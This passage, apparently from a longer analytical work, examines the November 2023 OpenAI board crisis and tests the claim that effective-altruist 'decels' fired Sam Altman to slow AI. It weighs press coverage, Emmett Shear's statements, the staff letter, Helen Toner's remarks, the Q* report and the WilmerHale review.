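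Emmett Shear posted a chart of the factions in the AI debate on 18 November, the day after Sam Altman's firing. The chart defined a "doomer" as someone who wanted to "slow down capabilities research". Shear became OpenAI's interim CEO on 19 November.

### The backlash

Accelerationists now had what looked like proof of claim 2, that the directors wanted to slow AI down, because the board had chosen a chief executive who called himself a doomer and wanted AI development slowed by more than half. According to Vice, Andreessen had spent the weekend sharing posts that presented the firing as a victory for "safetyists", "doomers" and "decels" over e/acc. Until Sunday night, people making this argument had relied on the directors' affiliations and on anonymous leaks, but now they could also quote the new chief executive.

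News profiles made the same connection. Axios' *Who is Emmett Shear, OpenAI's new interim CEO after Altman's ouster* (2023) put his support for a "slowdown" near the top. Tech Newsday suggested that the podcast interview might be "one key" to why the board had chosen him. 404 Media described the board as mainly people "terrified" of an AI apocalypse, including D'Angelo, and wrote that the choice of Shear made sense "through this lens". Gizmodo's *Former OpenAI CEO*, published after Shear had left, went furthest and said the board had "undoubtedly" picked him for his doomer views. Tech Newsday, 404 Media and Gizmodo did not cite a director or anyone else who had taken part in the search. Vice was more careful, and wrote that it was unclear how much ideology had influenced the board, "if at all".

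404 Media also found a link between Shear and Yudkowsky. Between 2010 and 2015, Yudkowsky wrote *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a 660,000-word fan fiction that is meant to teach people to reason better and is popular among effective altruists. Near the end, a Quidditch player named Emmett Shear falls off his broomstick. Yudkowsky gave such cameos to readers who made fan art, or whose friends did, and Shear had described his as a birthday gift. The cameo and Shear's podcast remarks show that he had been reading Yudkowsky for years, but 404 Media did not call him an effective altruist, and being a fan of the book does not make him one.

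Other people searched his account for embarrassing posts and found one from July in which he wrote that each paycheck from an internship at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had felt like payment for "a little chunk of my soul". SCMP's *OpenAI’s new ‘super opinionated’ CEO Emmett Shear*, a Bloomberg report, added an August exchange about sexual fetishes in which he had cited Wikipedia on how many women have fantasies about non-consensual sex. He hung up when a Bloomberg reporter phoned him. The day before the firing, he had also posted that most of a chief executive's job was "very automatable".

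These posts had nothing to do with why the directors had fired Altman, but they suggested that the board had not checked its new chief executive carefully, or had not had time to. VentureBeat asked whether anyone had vetted him. It also listed the Nazi post and the one about sexual fantasies as two cases of Shear "gleefully" joining fringe conversations, which hid that the Nazi post was an argument about AI risk. In an update that Monday afternoon, VentureBeat reported that Vinod Khosla, OpenAI's first venture capital backer, was publicly campaigning for Shear to resign.

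OpenAI's staff were also hostile to Shear. Gizmodo reported that employees responded to the announcement of his appointment on Slack, the company's messaging system, with an emoji that spelled out an obscenity. They also reportedly refused to attend an all-hands meeting with him. But they had been demanding Altman's return before Shear was named, and would probably have reacted the same way to anyone the board appointed.

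### Shear's account of the firing

Early on Monday 20 November, Shear explained on X why he had accepted the job. He called OpenAI one of the most important companies in existence and said he had felt "a duty to help if I could". He had spent the day talking to directors, investors and employees. He wrote that the board that hired him had handled the process and communications around the firing "very badly", and that this had damaged trust in the company.

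Shear promised that in his first 30 days he would hire an independent investigator to report on the events that led to Altman's removal, talk to as many employees, partners, investors and customers as he could, and rebuild the management team. Depending on what he learned, he would push for changes to the company, including "significant governance changes if necessary", but he did not promise to slow anything down.

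Shear addressed the coup account in a postscript, writing that he had "checked on the reasoning behind the change" before he took the job. He said the board had not removed Altman "over any specific disagreement on safety" and that its reasoning was "completely different from that". He added that he was "not crazy enough" to take the job without the board's support for "commercializing our awesome models".

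The coup account does not fit well with "completely different", or with the assurance that the board would support sales. According to that account, the decels on the board could not tolerate Altman's commercial push, yet they had apparently told his successor that he could continue it. A supporter could point to the word "specific" and argue that the directors might have wanted a slower company without having quarrelled with Altman over a particular model or test, but that reading does not fit those remarks well either.

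A stronger objection is that Shear was repeating what the directors had told him, and it is unclear how much they told him. Bloomberg reported that he threatened to quit unless the board explained why it had fired Altman, and Gizmodo concluded that he must have accepted the job without knowing the reason. His own post contradicts Gizmodo's conclusion. The directors may have given him an outline on Sunday, and he may then have asked for details or evidence, but in that case his denial rested on less information than it seemed to. As a self-described doomer who needed to keep OpenAI's staff, customers and Microsoft, he also had a practical motive to deny that the firing had been about safety, whether or not it had been.

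Still, Lightcap had told the staff much the same thing on Saturday. Both men had heard it from the directors, so they are not independent witnesses to the motive. But although Lightcap wanted Altman back and Shear was there to replace him, both understood from separate conversations with the board that safety was not the reason for the firing.

### The board's other candidates

Whether Shear's views are evidence of the board's motive depends on how the directors came to choose him. The Information's *Former GitHub CEO Friedman, Scale AI Founder Wang Declined OpenAI Top Job* reported that before Shear accepted, the board offered the post to Nat Friedman and Alexandr Wang, and both declined. Friedman is a former chief executive of GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, and a prolific investor in AI start-ups. Wang co-founded and ran Scale AI, which supplies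 AI companies with training data. The article cited unnamed people familiar with the matter and did not report which man the board asked first, or whether the board approached Shear while waiting for their answers.

The Information also did not describe what either man thought about the dangers of AI. Their large commercial interest in the industry's growth proves little about their opinions, since Altman had a similar interest and signed the extinction statement. Neither man was known for wanting to slow AI down, and neither was Murati, the directors' first choice. If the offers to Friedman and Wang came before the one to Shear, then Shear, the only known doomer on the list, was at best the board's fourth choice. Directors who had fired Altman to slow AI down would more likely have started with someone like Shear. The board's approach to Anthropic, which witnesses later described under oath,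 fits the coup account better, because that company's founders had left OpenAI partly over safety.

The board could also choose only from the few people who would take the job. By Sunday night, the new chief executive could expect hostile staff, angry investors and a board that would not explain its actions. Someone with a good career elsewhere had little reason to accept unless they believed that a great deal depended on what happened to OpenAI. People who think AI may destroy the world do believe this, so whoever accepted was more likely than the average executive to be a doomer, even if the directors had no preference.

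The directors may well have chosen Shear partly for his concern about AI safety. Mowshowitz thought him "a truly excellent pick" for a board that wanted an outsider who took extinction risk seriously. But a board can want a cautious successor without having fired the last chief executive for a lack of caution. Shear's appointment is therefore some evidence that the directors cared about safety, which OpenAI's charter required of them anyway, but only weak evidence of why they dismissed Altman.

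### The staff letter and Sutskever's regret

On Monday morning, OpenAI's employees published a letter to the board. The signatories wrote that they might leave for the new Microsoft unit, which had assured them of jobs for all, unless every director resigned and the board reinstated Altman and Brockman. They also asked for two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd". Taylor was a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Hurd had left OpenAI's board in July. Mowshowitz counted 505 signatures out of about 770 employees in the first version. Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023) reported that at least 725 employees, about 94 per cent of the staff, had signed by Tuesday.

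The signatories accused the directors of incompetence and of negotiating in bad faith. They did not mention effective altruism or accuse the board of trying to slow the company down, and they cited OpenAI's work on AI safety with pride. If ideologues had captured the board, OpenAI's employees were well placed to notice, and they had a strong incentive to say so in a letter demanding that the directors resign. They objected that the board had replaced Murati "against the best interests of the company", but they did not name Shear or criticize his opinions.

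Two passages in the letter still helped the coup account. The signatories wrote that executives had repeatedly asked for specific facts and that the directors had "never provided any written evidence". If so, the directors were withholding their reasons from the company's own leaders as well as from the public, which made it more reasonable to suspect that their complaint about candour was a pretext (claim 3). The signatories also wrote that the board had told the executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission".

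An accelerationist could hear that remark as a confession, but it was a defensible reading of OpenAI's founding documents, which ranked the mission above the business. The signatories did not name the director who made the remark or say what question it answered. Whatever the context, it was reckless to say this to executives whose livelihoods depended on the company, and it suggests that at least one director was willing to put the mission ahead of the company's survival. It does not explain why the board had fired Altman three days earlier.

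The number of signatures is better evidence of support for Altman among employees than of the directors' motives. Most employees knew no more about the reasons for the firing than the public did. They also stood to lose money, since a share sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion was due to close within weeks. But some took a risk by signing, because they were in the United States on work visas.

The most surprising signature was the twelfth, Sutskever's. "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions," he posted on Monday morning, adding that he had never intended to harm OpenAI and would do everything he could to reunite the company. Altman reposted this with three heart emojis. Jan Leike, Sutskever's co-lead on the OpenAI team working to control superintelligent AI, also called on the board to resign.

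Sutskever's reversal is hard to reconcile with a plan to save the world from Altman's recklessness, though someone who feared AI might have had a reason to reverse. If most of the staff moved to Microsoft, the same people would build the same technology without a charity in control of them, and such a person might think that the worst outcome available. Sutskever did not give this or any other reason. He said he regretted his part in the firing, but he did not withdraw the complaint that Altman had not been candid or call the grounds for the firing false.

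The board kept control after he changed sides, because D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner were still a majority of its four directors. But Toner and McCauley could not hold out without D'Angelo.

### Altman's return and Shear's exit

*OpenAI’s new CEO once labeled himself ‘super opinionated’* (Chloe Taylor, 2023) quotes a CNBC interview from Monday in which Nadella said that he wanted Altman and Brockman to have "a fantastic home" if they did not go back to OpenAI, and that the choice lay with OpenAI's board, leadership and employees. Negotiations resumed, and Bloomberg reported that Shear was helping to mediate them. He could lose his job as interim chief executive if they produced a deal.

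Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive. Bret Taylor would chair a new board with Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo, who kept his seat. Toner and McCauley, the two directors with clear ties to effective altruism, left the board, as did Sutskever. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back, and Altman agreed to an internal investigation into his conduct.

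Shear wrote that he was "deeply pleased by this result" after "72 very intense hours of work", in a post reproduced in *Emmett Shear lasted just 72 hours as Sam Altman's replacement* (Taylor, 2023). He said he had not known the right path when he arrived, and that this one had "maximized safety alongside doing right by all stakeholders involved". Gizmodo timed his tenure at 55 hours and 32 minutes.

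Accelerationists had taken Shear's appointment as evidence of a plot to slow AI down, but he helped bring Altman back and publicly called this the safest outcome. On Wednesday Altman answered one of his posts with "lol love you Emmett". Shear had good reasons to be gracious as he left, and little choice once nearly the whole staff had threatened to quit, but he could have left without mentioning safety. He was not in charge long enough for anyone to learn whether he would have tried to slow OpenAI, and he left without hiring the investigator he had promised.

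Shear later co-founded Softmax, a start-up that studies alignment, the problem that had made him a target. Alignment is the task of getting AI systems to act in keeping with human interests. On 17 November 2025, exactly two years after the firing, Andreessen's firm, a16z, published a podcast interview with him, *Emmett Shear on Building AI That Actually Cares* (2025). In it, he argued for going beyond attempts to control and steer AI, and hoped that people and AI systems could become teammates if researchers got alignment right.

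## 20 November to December 2023: from X to opinion pages and news reports

By Monday 20 November, the coup account had spread from X to Fortune. Roberts (2023), in *OpenAI’s crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, quoted a post by Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. "If this is really some EA, decel, AI safety coup", Armstrong wrote, the board had "just torched $80B of value" and investors would sue. Over the following days, opinion writers dropped Armstrong's "if" and tried to supply the argument that the posts had lacked.

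### The fullest written versions

Vinod Khosla, the OpenAI investor who was calling for Shear to resign, made his case in an opinion article for The Information. He wrote that the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism' and its misapplication" could have set back the benefits of AI, such as free doctors for everyone and nearly free tutors for every child. He also complained that the directors lacked business experience. "Fancy titles", he wrote, can give people a false sense that they understand how start-ups innovate. His example was Toner's title at Georgetown, though he didn't name her.

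Khosla's two complaints are separate, since a director can know little about start-ups without belonging to any movement. He also argued that the best companies are run by their founders, and that the benefits of good founders far outweigh the harm done by bad ones. Anyone who believes this will object to almost any board that dismisses a founder, whatever its reasons. Khosla disclosed his interest by introducing himself as OpenAI's first venture investor.

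The board had hinted at misconduct, but Lightcap's memo to the staff then ruled out "malfeasance". The Daily Beast's contributor, writing while Shear was still in charge, therefore concluded that the complaint about candour was a "flimsy pretext" (claim 3) and that the real reason was ideology. In the contributor's account, the directors believed that superintelligent AI might wipe out humanity, and they had exiled "perceived heretics" who developed it too fast (claim 2).

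This argument depends on quoting only half of a sentence from Lightcap's memo. The contributor quoted Lightcap ruling out malfeasance but omitted that he also ruled out anything related to OpenAI's "safety" practices. If the memo is good enough evidence that Altman had done nothing wrong, it should also count against the idea that he was fired over safety.

The contributor's other evidence was mostly the directors' affiliations and Shear's old posts, but one item was new. In June 2023, Toner had argued in Foreign Affairs against Altman's warning that too much regulation could let China overtake the United States, so the two had disagreed publicly about AI policy five months before the firing. But they disagreed about what governments should do, and a director can favour regulation without wanting to slow her own company. The contributor also mentioned Georgetown's financial links with China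 and the persecution of the Uyghurs, neither of which is relevant to why four people voted to remove Altman.

Mike Solana made the most ambitious version of the claim in *OpenAI, the Complete Story*, written for his publication Pirate Wires after Altman's return. He described "a handful of decel cult members" who had "hacked" the nonprofit to save the world from an imaginary demon. Besides insulting the directors, he offered an explanation of how a movement could influence a board without giving it orders. OpenAI's directors held no shares in the business, so they would not profit from its success. Solana argued that people with no money at stake compete for status instead, and that these directors wanted it only from other effective altruists. In his account, few people had more status in that circle than Eliezer Yudkowsky, so the directors would tend to do what he and his admirers approved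 of.

This is plausible for Toner and McCauley, who had spent years in EA organisations. It is a poor explanation for D'Angelo and Sutskever, whose votes they needed. D'Angelo's reputation depended on Silicon Valley, where firing Altman could only hurt it, and Solana himself called him the "lone, arguably sane board member". Solana also pointed out that D'Angelo owned a competing product, which would be a financial motive unrelated to status among effective altruists. Solana could not decide about Sutskever. Perhaps the others had persuaded him in the language of effective altruism, he wrote, or perhaps they were all sincere members of a cult. His only evidence for either was reports that rapid progress at OpenAI might have frightened Sutskever.

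Solana's history of the company also contradicts claim 4, that effective altruists had infiltrated it. By his account, they had always been part of the AI community, and Altman could not have built OpenAI without their support, so he courted them by taking no equity, accepting nonprofit control and calling for regulation in Washington. He also balanced the effective altruists on the board with more pragmatic directors, until he lost control of who sat on it. If that is right, Altman invited them in, which is hard to reconcile with Verdon's "Infiltrate. Subvert. Co-opt."

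Unlike the Daily Beast's contributor, Solana also criticised his own side. A friend who worked on a rival language model had told him that the choice was now "decels vs Microsoft", and that this was insane. Some of the keenest supporters of start-ups in the technology industry had spent days cheering a plan to move OpenAI's staff into one of the world's largest corporations. Solana asked what Microsoft's control of such a powerful technology would mean for censorship and competition, and why nobody seemed to care. "Our own cult, perhaps?" he wrote. He ended by asking why his side had been cheering, though he still thought that Microsoft would probably have been a better owner than the directors.

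The coup account may be part of the answer, because people who believed that a doomsday cult controlled OpenAI had little reason to be choosy about who took it over.

### The milder version in the news

News organisations mostly left out the cult accusation but kept the idea of two camps. The Economist gave *The Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split* the subtitle "Doomers and boomers are fighting for AI dominance". In Fortune, Roberts wrote that "at least two" directors had ties to effective altruism, that Sutskever's position was unclear, and that it was hard to know how much the movement had contributed to the crisis. But the headline called the crisis a "black eye" for effective altruism, and Roberts opened the article by comparing Altman's OpenAI with Bankman-Fried's FTX.

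Roberts also repeated The Atlantic's report that Sutskever had led employees in chanting "Feel the AGI!" at a holiday party in 2022. He took this as a sign of cult-like behaviour. But the chant is odd for a decel, because it celebrates the approach of the technology that decels supposedly want to delay.

The Atlantic's report of 19 November, by Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel, was the best available evidence for the two camps. They wrote that ChatGPT's success had pulled OpenAI in opposite directions and worsened "already present ideological rifts". The next day Willison (2023), a software developer who blogs about AI, wrote that their article "strongly supports the theory" that the firing came from disagreements about speed, commercialisation and safety. The article is evidence that people at the company had those disagreements. But three of the four directors who voted against Altman did not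 work there, so a rift among the staff could explain their votes only if it had influenced them.

In her book *Empire of AI* (2025), Hao continued to see the firing as ideological. According to Big Think, she explains in the introductory chapter that Altman's side thought only a for-profit company could raise enough money to build AGI, while the other side thought private capital would get in the way of OpenAI's mission. Someone could take either side of this dispute about money and control without being an effective altruist or wanting AI to slow down.

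Semafor, which had counted three directors with "deep ties" to effective altruism, accused the movement of incompetence. It wrote that effective altruists seemed "more effective on message boards than in boardrooms". The Wall Street Journal described a close-knit movement in which some people lived together or had started businesses together. A reader of either could conclude that effective altruism contributed to a botched firing without believing that anyone had planned a takeover.

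Some columnists were much less restrained. On 26 November, in *Sam Altman and the cult of effective altruism*, published in the British magazine Spiked, Orlowski likened the movement to a cross between the QAnon conspiracy movement and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs. He cited the Journal's details about effective altruists' social life as evidence that the movement was a cult, and wrote that OpenAI was "founded on the principles of EA" and that its board "consists of EA enthusiasts". Roberts had counted at least two such directors six days earlier, but Orlowski applied the label to the whole board. His claim about the founding was also wrong, since the company's certificate of incorporation commits it to charitable purposes and not to any movement's principles.

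By the end of the month, a conflict between the two camps had become a standard explanation for the crisis. *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (2023), a Columbia Journalism Review article reviewing the coverage, said Toner was "seen as a leading figure" in effective altruism. It reported that "some observers" thought she wanted to go slowly while Altman wanted to accelerate. It also quoted the technology analyst Benedict Evans, who thought the whole drama "came from trying to slow down AI" and would speed it up instead. Evans called the firing a "half-baked coup by three people", though four board members had voted for it.

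The framing still appeared in the press after one of the directors directly denied it. On 7 December, Toner told the Wall Street Journal that the firing was about a lack of trust, not AI safety. She had already written on X, after leaving the board, that "we were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work". Robison (2023) reported both statements for Fortune in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*, but also quoted Khosla's line about religion and wrote that effective altruism's caution about AGI "appeared to be at the core of the clash". Toner had an obvious interest in denying this, but the only evidence Robison cited for it was Toner's ties to the movement and the opinion of an investor who had wanted Altman back.

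### The same camps with a different hero

Ed Zitron, who runs a public relations agency and writes a newsletter critical of the technology industry, told almost the same story but sympathised with the board. In *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity*, an opinion piece for Scientific American, he described the departed directors as "technological idealists" and wrote that "a conspiracy of extremely rich people" had stripped the nonprofit of its power because they disliked one of its decisions. He called the outcome "a resounding victory" for effective accelerationists.

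Zitron's version had an advantage over Khosla's because it could explain Altman's return by the pressure that investors and Microsoft had publicly put on the board, without guessing at secret loyalties. But Zitron was no better informed about the firing. He wrote that "we don't actually know why Altman was fired", then in the same sentence attributed the firing to a conflict between the company's for-profit and nonprofit sides, which nobody had established. Like the Daily Beast's contributor, he inferred the board's motive from the kind of people he took the directors to be.

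The Nation's *How Sam Altman Ran Afoul of the Keepers of the AI Faith* called Altman's attempt to return and defeat his enemies on the board a "countercoup". An academic at the University of Edinburgh rejected the choice between doomers and boomers, and argued that regulators should focus on harms AI was already causing, including bias, the models' water and carbon footprint, and psychological harm to the gig workers who clean up the models. On that view, the press had presented a quarrel between two groups within one industry as the whole debate about AI.

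### "Consistent with the mission"

Those who thought the directors were fanatics could point to one director's statement that allowing OpenAI's destruction "would be consistent with the mission". The staff letter quoted it without naming her, but The New York Times soon identified her as Toner. Solana, citing the newspaper, wrote that Toner had told OpenAI's chief strategy officer that destroying the company "would fulfill her mission as a board member", and added, "Very fucked up crazy person!"

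If the company's collapse would be "consistent with" the mission, the nonprofit could still pursue that mission afterwards, whereas "fulfil" implies that collapse was the goal. The Columbia Journalism Review kept the original wording but added a reason, that destroying OpenAI would in theory stop anyone associated with the company from building a dangerous AI. Neither the staff letter nor Toner's later explanation includes that reason.

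In the Wall Street Journal interview, Toner said that an OpenAI lawyer, whom she did not name, had warned her that the firing might bring down the company, and that she would breach her legal duties as a director if she did not resign at once. Her remark was a reply to this warning, which she considered an "intimidation tactic". The Decoder's *The reason for firing Sam Altman was "to strengthen OpenAI"* summarised the point she says she was making, that the nonprofit's mission did not "by definition" require the for-profit company to survive. She also said that Altman's firing was meant to strengthen OpenAI.

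She gave her account more than two weeks later, when the remark had already damaged her, and it is unclear whether anyone else present has confirmed the lawyer's exact words. But she did not deny making the remark, and her explanation fits the wording in the staff letter, since someone just told that the law obliges her to save the company might well answer that her duty is to the mission.

OpenAI's 2018 charter supports her on the principle. It says the company's primary fiduciary duty is to humanity, and it commits OpenAI to "stop competing with and start assisting" another project that comes close to building AGI first, if that project shares its values and takes safety seriously. The founders had therefore imagined at least one situation in which OpenAI should stop competing for the sake of its mission. OpenAI had also warned investors that the mission came before profit.

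Toner's remark was weaker as a judgement about that weekend. The charter commits OpenAI to stepping aside for a careful competitor, but in November 2023 the directors faced losing most of their staff to Microsoft, which had no such charter and would have answered to its shareholders. The company's collapse might have left the nonprofit with hardly any means of pursuing its mission. Even if Toner was right that the mission did not by definition depend on the company, she may have underestimated how much it did in practice.

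The remark is poor evidence for the coup account. Toner made it after the firing, in reply to a threat, so it shows how much she was prepared to risk to defend the decision, but not why she had made that decision.

### The Q* report

A Reuters story seemed to supply what the coup account was missing, an event that could have frightened the directors into acting. Anonymous sources described a development in OpenAI's research called Q* (pronounced "Q-star"), and Reuters suggested that it might have played a part in the firing. According to CJR, the system seemed able to do basic mathematics without outside help. Zitron put it at grade-school level. Some observers thought this implied that the system could reason logically, which they regarded as a major step towards AGI.

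The story gave a name, Q*, to the secret breakthrough rumoured since the weekend. If the directors had learned of Q* and panicked, that would explain why and when the events alleged in claim 2 happened.

But believers in the coup account had reason to be wary of the Q* story. In one version, Altman had kept Q* secret from the board. If he had, he was less than candid about something that mattered greatly to OpenAI's mission, and the directors' stated reason for firing him was true. The Q* story could therefore support claim 2 only by casting doubt on claim 3, that the stated reason was a pretext.

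By 30 November, the Columbia Journalism Review noted, several sources had already disputed both that Q* was a major advance and that it had led to Altman's removal. Zitron mentioned reports refuting the story even as he repeated it. Toner's statement a week later that the firing was not about safety also counts against it. Q* may have been an advance in OpenAI's research, but only anonymous sources connected it to the board's vote, and other anonymous sources contradicted them.

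### The campaign by Altman's side

The directors hardly defended themselves in public during the crisis, while Altman had experienced help. Brian Chesky, chief executive of the home-rental company Airbnb and a close friend of Altman's, advised him and argued for his return, according to press reports collected in Skift's *Airbnb CEO Brian Chesky Was Actively Involved in Sam Altman’s Return*. Altman later credited Chesky and the investor Ron Conway with saving the company and stopping him "from making several mistakes", according to *Sam Altman says Airbnb’s CEO and a ‘legendary’ VC saved OpenAI* (Rogelberg, 2025).

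Chris Lehane, who had worked in Bill Clinton's White House and been Airbnb's policy chief, was also involved. Reuters' *Political veteran Chris Lehane nearing deal to join OpeanAI, The Information reports* (2024) repeated a report that Lehane had been consulting for Altman for more than a year, and that his work had included "handling his temporary ouster". The original report relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter and didn't explain whether "handling" meant advising Altman, speaking to journalists or something else.

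Tasha McCauley described another part of the campaign in a video deposition that Musk's lawyers played to the jury in May 2026. According to Piedmont Exedra, she said that she and other directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning OpenAI employees and telling them, "There's been an evil coup." McCauley was repeating what others had told the board, and she had been on the losing side, so her testimony is better evidence of what the directors were hearing than of Altman's words. It would not be surprising if he had said something similar, since he had just lost his job without warning and employees were using the word "coup" to Sutskever that same Friday.

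The calls would have met little competition because the directors stayed silent. Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, writes in her 2025 book *The Optimist* that the directors had counted on Murati to calm the staff while they looked for a new chief executive. Murati had given them some of their most detailed evidence about Altman's management, and they felt they could not reveal that she had. She then led her colleagues in demanding his return. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from the book, presents the crisis as a series of accusations and shifting alliances. If Hagey is right, the directors had an ordinary reason for staying silent, which was to protect a source who had changed sides, but to outsiders they seemed to have no explanation.

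Several facts about the campaign are therefore well supported. Altman had powerful friends working for his return, he reportedly had a professional political adviser, and the directors heard that he and Brockman were calling the firing a coup. The campaign and the posts on X also clearly overlap in one person, Conway, whom Altman thanked and who had called the firing "a Board coup" on the first day.

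But Conway did not mention effective altruism, and there was no reference to it in the words McCauley reported. Calling a firing an evil coup is different from claiming that a particular movement planned it to slow AI down. No public message, payment or witness shows that Altman, Lehane or Chesky gave that explanation to Andreessen, Verdon or Solana, or asked anyone to spread it. One could infer a link because the two groups wanted the same outcome and moved in the same circles. But accelerationists had been attacking effective altruists for months and did not need instructions. Christian Lewis was blaming doomers within about eight hours of the announcement.

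There is better evidence that some writers openly borrowed from the accelerationists. Infonomena's *Disaster Altruism and the Weekend Revolution at OpenAI* placed the firing in a series with Covid and FTX, as the work of a political movement that wanted to control important technologies and censor its critics. The writer then recommended Andreessen as the "obvious alternative and antidote".

Many other people stood to gain from the two-camps story. Khosla had an investment to protect. Employees had a share sale coming up, and they could resent the board more easily if they saw its members as fanatics. Zitron's version supported his wider argument that the technology industry puts growth above everything else. OpenAI may have benefited from the idea that a breakthrough had frightened its directors. Tech Policy Press' *The Saga at OpenAI* called this speculation "a marketing boost", because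 it made the company's products seem "both powerful and fearsome". These interests help explain why the story spread so quickly in so many versions, but each version still has to be judged on its evidence.

### The first replies from effective altruists and their critics

Garrison Lovely published one of the earliest detailed replies in Obsolete the day after Semafor's article, which had blamed the botched firing on the effective altruism movement's detachment from practical experience. Lovely argued against counting D'Angelo as an effective altruist, and his argument also undermined Semafor's explanation. He pointed out that half of the people who fired Altman, D'Angelo and Sutskever, held senior positions at multibillion-dollar companies they had co-founded and had only shallow ties to effective altruism. If the firing was incompetent, experienced technology executives shared the blame.

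He also noticed that Semafor's reporters used Bankman-Fried's failures as evidence against effective altruism without mentioning his investment in Semafor. Bankman-Fried had once been its largest outside investor, providing $10 million of the $25 million it raised before its launch. The omission does not make their argument wrong, but they did think it worth mentioning that he had backed a prediction market that effective altruists used.

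Lovely offered a different precedent for the firing, writing that Paul Graham, the founder of Y Combinator, had removed Altman as its head in 2019 over concerns that he was putting his own interests before the organisation's. Graham later denied firing him. If Lovely's version is right, someone with no connection to AI safety had lost confidence in Altman for a reason much like the one OpenAI's board gave.

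Lovely thought effective altruism deserved some blame. He had long felt that the movement should respect experience more, and he criticised its habit of celebrating heroic individuals, such as Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who may have prevented a nuclear war. He thought effective altruists should put more effort into building strong institutions, because a movement that relies on heroes has to judge their characters perfectly. OpenAI's nonprofit structure had proved too weak to withstand a charismatic founder backed by Microsoft.

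Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who had put millions into EA-linked charities and AI start-ups, reached a similar conclusion. He told Semafor that the crisis showed "the fragility of voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes" and that the world should not rely on them. Semafor described him as a prominent backer of the movement who now questioned the merits of running companies on its philosophy. A participant on the EA Forum called the article "a pretty poor piece of journalism" and objected that Tallinn had not spoken against effective altruism, only said that such arrangements were not enough. But Semafor's wording was close to that, and Tallinn himself had called the governance EA-motivated.

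Other participants in the forum were more critical of their own movement. One argued that effective altruists had tried to "play politics" with Altman and had done it badly. They had given him money and credibility in return for a board seat without good reason to trust him, and had then mostly avoided criticising him. Toner had even apologised for mild criticism in an academic paper. The directors had then fired Altman without warning or a chance to respond. The participant wondered whether effective altruists should learn to play politics better or give it up and act on principle, or whether they had been in a weak position and done as well as anyone could.

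This criticism is nearly the opposite of claim 4. Verdon had accused effective altruists of a long-term plan to capture OpenAI, while this critic accused them of trusting Altman too easily and having no good plan for when they stopped trusting him. Both assumed, however, that "EA" had acted as a single body, first in backing Altman and then in firing him. Different people made Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant and the board's 2023 decision, and two of the four board members who voted to fire Altman were not effective altruists.

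## December 2023 to 2025: the reasons given by the directors, the company's review and reporters

In December 2023 the Washington Post reported that senior employees had complained to OpenAI's board that Altman was psychologically abusive, and that these complaints were a major factor in his firing. The newspaper relied on two people with knowledge of the matter, according to The Daily Beast's *Senior OpenAI Leaders Claimed Sam Altman Was ‘Psychologically Abusive’ Before Ouster*. The two sources also said that several directors had had similar experiences with Altman, and that some felt he had lied to them to try to get another director off the board.

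The Post's headline, which the essayist Gwern lists in a bibliography about Altman, mentioned delays at the company that Altman's behaviour had reportedly caused. If so, some of the people who turned the board against him thought he was slowing OpenAI down, which fits the coup account badly.

Both sources were anonymous and may have been directors, or friends of directors, with an unpopular decision to defend. Toner and McCauley made the same complaint under their own names after OpenAI's lawyers had reported.

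### The WilmerHale review

Altman had agreed to an investigation as part of the deal that brought him back. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, two of the three members of the new board, formed a committee to oversee it. In December OpenAI (2023) announced that the committee had interviewed several law firms and chosen Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin of WilmerHale. The lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including with the former directors, their advisers and OpenAI's executives. On 8 March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings.

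The lawyers concluded that a breakdown in trust between Altman and the old board led to his firing. They found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, "the pace of development", the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers or business partners. They also concluded that the directors' announcement of 17 November "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales".

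If these findings are right, claims 2 and 3 are both false. The lawyers ruled out both safety and pace as reasons for the firing. Lightcap and Shear had already denied that it was about safety, but neither had mentioned pace, so a believer in the coup account could still have argued that the directors wanted a slower company without having any particular safety complaint. The lawyers' finding about the announcement means that the directors gave their real reason for firing Altman. It doesn't establish that they were right to think he had been less than candid.

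The lawyers also found that the old board had acted in a hurry, without warning important people, making a full inquiry or letting Altman answer its concerns. They found that the directors had expected the firing to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. They concluded that the board had acted within its "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

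A reader commenting on Mowshowitz's *OpenAI: Helen Toner Speaks* (2024) took that last phrase as a sign that the lawyers had found no lies, since lying to a board would surely mandate removal. But a board can forgive a lie, so a finding that Altman's conduct did not mandate removal doesn't show that he told the truth. OpenAI also did not report any finding that he had lied, so his critics can't cite the review as proof that he did.

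Taylor told reporters that the review had concluded the old board "acted in good faith", according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024). He and Summers owed their seats to Altman's return, and they announced on the same day that Altman would rejoin the board. It would therefore have suited them to report that ideologues had fired an honest man over the speed of his work. They instead said that four directors, one of whom still served with them, had sincerely stopped trusting him.

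But OpenAI also had strong reasons to assure customers and investors that its products and accounts were not the problem. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, was investigating whether OpenAI's investors had been misled. A company in that position would want to publish a denial covering safety, finances and statements to investors, as OpenAI did.

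Nobody outside OpenAI can check the findings against the evidence, because the company published only a summary. OODA Loop wrote that the lawyers submitted a report, but OpenAI mentioned only that they had briefed the committee several times. In April 2026 The New Yorker reported that no written report had ever come out, although many employees and executives had expected one. Altman recalled that the new directors had received oral briefings on the details, but someone involved disputed this. Mowshowitz, who had suspected in 2024 that the summary was only "technically correct", said anyone who wanted to conclude more from it should first see the report.

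### Toner and McCauley's account

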